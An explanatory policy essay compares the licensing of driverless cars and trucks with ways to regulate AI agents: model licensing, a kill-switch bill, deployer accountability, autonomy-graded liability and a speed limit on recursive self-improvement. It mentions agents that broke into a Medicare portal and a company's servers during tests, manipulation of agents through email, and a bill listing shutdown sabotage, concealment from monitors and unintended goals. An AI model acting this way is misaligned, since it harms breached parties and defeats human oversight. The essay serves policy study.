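A law could require companies to earn permission in stages, as California does for self-driving cars. A company there tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy them commercially. The state revised its rules on 28 April 2026. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes stricter requirements for permits, reporting and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its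 intended use. Companies that run robotaxis must also satisfy a second regulator, the state's Public Utilities Commission. According to the trucking news site CDLLife, the Department of Motor Vehicles can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars drive. This gives the department an option between a warning and a shutdown when a problem occurs.

### What happened to Cruise

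On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October. It judged that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had shown DMV staff a video that ended before the dragging, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. The company could still test its cars with a safety driver, so the suspension ended only their fully autonomous operation. Cruise then stopped driverless trips nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

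Any authority enforcing a ban on AI agents would have a harder job than the DMV, which knew who ran the cars and could see whether they were still driving around empty. The DMV acted within about three weeks and didn't have to prove a crime first, but it depended on Cruise for evidence. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. The British Act makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator.

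### Are driverless cars safer?

The evidence for licensing comes largely from one company's record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers every mile that Waymo's taxis had driven without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal government and compares them with crash rates for human drivers of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas.

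Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. They also had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at junctions (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

These differences are large, and sampling error is unlikely to explain them. But the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The human rate for injury crashes was adjusted upward using an estimate of how many crashes go unreported to the police. Deaths are too rare to compare. Americans suffer roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected if humans had driven this distance. The study covers a few mostly warm cities and excludes motorways. Its human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, while the British Act requires at least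 the safety of a "careful and competent" driver.

Crash rates also don't include every harm. In July 2026, the federal road safety agency wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left several stuck in the road, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). California responded with SB 1246, signed in September. From July 2028, companies must provide technicians who can go to incidents in person, and any remote drivers must be based in the United States and hold American licences. Local authorities will be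 able to penalise a company whose car obstructs an emergency crew for more than 30 minutes. Because California already had a working licence system, the legislature could add these duties without revisiting whether cars may drive themselves.

### The fight over driverless trucks

Labour unions have tried to keep a human in heavy trucks, which would amount to a ban on full autonomy for one class of vehicle. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill to require this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He vetoed another in 2024. At the time, the state's DMV did not allow autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) on public roads.

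The April rules ended that exclusion, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). New India Abroad's *California adopts new rules* puts the testing requirement at 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Trucking Dive reports that trucks have to cover that distance in each of two phases, or a million miles in total. Twenty trucks each driving 500 miles a day would finish each phase in only 50 days.

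The Teamsters union sued over the rules in August (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026). DiFeliciantonio expected the dispute to reach Newsom's successor, who would have to weigh jobs against a priority of the technology industry (*Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). By late 2026, attempts to require a human in the cab had failed in California, except that the first half-million test miles still need a safety driver.

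A licence answers the safety objection to driverless trucks but not the union's objection about jobs. A ban would cover both.

### Why an agent is harder to license

A truck's domain is a set of roads that can be mapped, but an agent with a browser can reach much of the internet, and a regulator can't tell from its task where it will go. The agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal had started by researching medical spending. Test miles are informative because a million miles of driving repeats the same junctions and lane changes. An agent's past tasks are a weaker guide, since it might do ten thousand office tasks well and then receive an email from a fraudster who has studied how it reads email. Agents are also harder to monitor because any business can deploy one, whereas self-driving trucks are conspicuous and belong to a handful of companies.

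Some agents do have a bounded domain, though. A regulator could license the invoice agent to pay registered suppliers from one account, up to €5,000 each and €50,000 a day, and have the bank enforce those limits. Utah began a similar pilot for medicine in January 2026, run by the company Doctronic. Its software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval each time, once doctors have reviewed the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The list of drugs defines the software's domain. A legislature could license many professional tasks this way, but each task would need its own list, and there would be no such list for a general-purpose agent.

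The other option is to license the model without restricting its tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed such a system earlier in 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his plan for mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A government agency could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft.

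*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects this to lead to "safetywashing", in which companies continue dangerous development with official approval. He also points out that a company can do harm without deploying anything, for instance if spies steal its methods. The first objection is stronger. A car's safety case can cite millions of miles on the roads where the car will drive, but a new model with abilities its predecessors lacked has no comparable record.

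### A duty to keep systems stoppable

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would leave full autonomy legal but require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). These details come from the sponsor's draft of 13 July.

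The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through an online service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year. The agency would also determine which security incidents count, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

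The bill's threshold for computing spending is high. A training run of 10^25 operations, the trigger for the Sanders–Casar pause, takes about 6.5 million chip-hours on 2023 chips, or $13 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Because the bill's threshold is set in dollars, a model of the same size could drop below it as computing gets cheaper, unless the agency adjusted the definition.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from suspending one customer's account to a complete shutdown. Such incidents include:

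- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism;
- a system's pursuit of a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The agency would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not reply within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

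An off-switch requirement would give an American authority the power to halt a running AI system. No American AI law now does this, according to Perez's survey. The requirement would also be easier to enforce than a ban on autonomy, because an inspector can test an off-switch by using it and only a few companies are large enough to be covered.

The draft bill's weak point is its definition of an incident, which excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic incidents all began in tests. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in structured testing until they broke into another company's servers. The government could reply that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, but the bill doesn't settle the point. A model that a laboratory uses only internally might also fall outside the bill, which defines covered companies by the technology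 they sell to others. Congress could fix both gaps by covering any activity that reaches an outside system.

Even a perfect off-switch would not prevent every harm. It is no use until someone realises they need it, as the July attack showed, and it can't retrieve a payment or reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the danger from advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep control of the parameters. If Congress doesn't pass the bill, it lapses in early January like the others.

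### Someone who answers for every agent

A law could instead let agents act alone but require a known person or firm to be accountable for each one. The registers that scholars have proposed would show who that is. Lawmakers would still have to decide what that person or firm is accountable for and who is suitable for the role.

Naming an individual as responsible is risky because that person can be punished for a problem the company helped create. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been inattentive, but Uber had designed a job in which people find it hard to stay attentive. The British Act avoids this by making a company responsible for the driving and requiring it to have good repute and enough money to meet that responsibility.

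For self-driving cars, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible, because a passenger has no influence over the driving. For AI agents, it makes sense to hold the deployer responsible, because the deployer usually decides what the agent may do. A coding agent may also start twenty helper agents that each exist for a minute. Registering every helper would be pointless, but the deployer can answer for everything that runs under its account.

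An authority would have to observe much less than under a ban. It would need to trace an action to an account and the account to a firm, but not find out whether anyone had read the invoice. But the rule only helps after the damage is done, and only if the firm has enough money to be worth pursuing. A fraudster could register agents to a company with €100 in the bank. The rule would also permit a large company to run its whole accounts department without human judgement, as long as the company accepted responsibility for the results.

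### Should liability rise with autonomy?

A person who is answerable for an agent has to pay for the harm it causes only if the law makes them liable. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that someone was careless, which is difficult if the agent chose its own steps. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the agent caused the harm.

German road law already makes liability rise with autonomy. The keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable for injuries it causes, normally up to €5 million per accident, but up to €10 million if an automated or autonomous driving function caused them. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission instead proposed a milder directive on AI liability in 2022, then withdrew it in 2025.

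The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by defective software doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so if the invoice agent sends a company's money to a fraudster, the company can't use the directive to recover it.

Any rule that depends on autonomy needs a definition of it, but the definition is easier to apply here. A court examines the logs of one past action to determine whether a person decided on it, and doesn't have to classify a whole system beforehand. A mistake costs someone money but doesn't send anyone to prison.

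Grading liability by autonomy also gives companies a reason to add nominal human approval. Suppose an agent's errors cost outsiders €30,000 a year, and the law doubles the damages when no human approved the action. The company would owe €60,000. If a clerk approved everything without reading it, the company would owe half as much, even though the clerk prevented no errors. A court would need to disregard nominal approval, so it would again have to judge whether the review was real. Strict liability at one rate for every agent avoids this problem, because a reviewer then saves the company money only by stopping errors.

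Even then, the company might do without a reviewer. If a good one costs €50,000 a year and would prevent two-thirds of the errors, the company saves money by paying the victims instead. That is reasonable for misdirected payments, since the victims get their money back, but not for deaths or for a disaster so large that no company could pay.

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, addresses the last case. Weil would let courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. The idea is clever, but a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree about such probabilities by enormous factors. Liability also depends on victims finding out they were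 harmed, which is far from certain after the Medicare breach.

### Amodei's speed limit

Lawmakers can also restrict autonomy only in particular activities, as California has for dismissals and Illinois has for therapy. The most ambitious recent proposal of this kind concerns AI research done by AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

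Amodei regards self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models already write code that filters training data. At the other, which he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a model would build its successor, and that successor the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks any company would be unwise to do this. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety work.

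Anthropic will try a 14-day delay on its own, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

A speed limit of this kind avoids having to define when AI research is "fully autonomous", but it needs a test for "significantly greater capabilities". Otherwise, a company could release ten small upgrades without having to wait for any of them. Someone must also separate research that improves capabilities from safety research, although a model that finds errors in training code can serve both. An evaluator inside the laboratory could check the logs to see which model did which job, which is realistic because there are only a few laboratories to cover.

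Using a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement. He estimates that it would delay the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

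The two estimates agree, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that his figures are medians of wide distributions. The mechanism is still convincing without the numbers, because a laboratory that always has its previous model in use loses only the new model's advantage over it.

Supporters of a ban were unimpressed. Representative Casar repeated that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and Senator Sanders said that someone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, according to Common Dreams (2026). Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, argued that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog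 near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading the new essay.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said the only federal bill the company had supported did none of what the essay proposes. His criticism is a good reason to watch how Anthropic lobbies, but it is not evidence about whether the speed limit would work.

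Amodei gives three reasons against pausing or stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also considers a pause infeasible.

Lifland also starts from the rivalry with China but reaches a different conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. Because a slowdown in one country therefore can't last long enough, he thinks the United States should pause AI research now to show that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume research only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The disagreement is over how long safety research needs. A national speed limit that an agency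 could extend might be enough if the research takes a year or two. If it takes ten, neither the speed limit nor a ban in one country would be enough, and the ban would mainly be useful as an opening offer in negotiations.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit on the same day. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that they want to cap how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities, and to raise the cap as safeguards improve. This cap on capability has the same measurement problems as the Sanders–Casar definition, and so far the proposal has no legislator to solve them.

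Neither proposal would affect most of the autonomous systems that people use. A company could comply with Amodei's speed limit while its older models ran thousands of unsupervised experiments overnight. The waiting period would also have allowed the July agents' hacking test, because it restricts research that improves future models, not testing.
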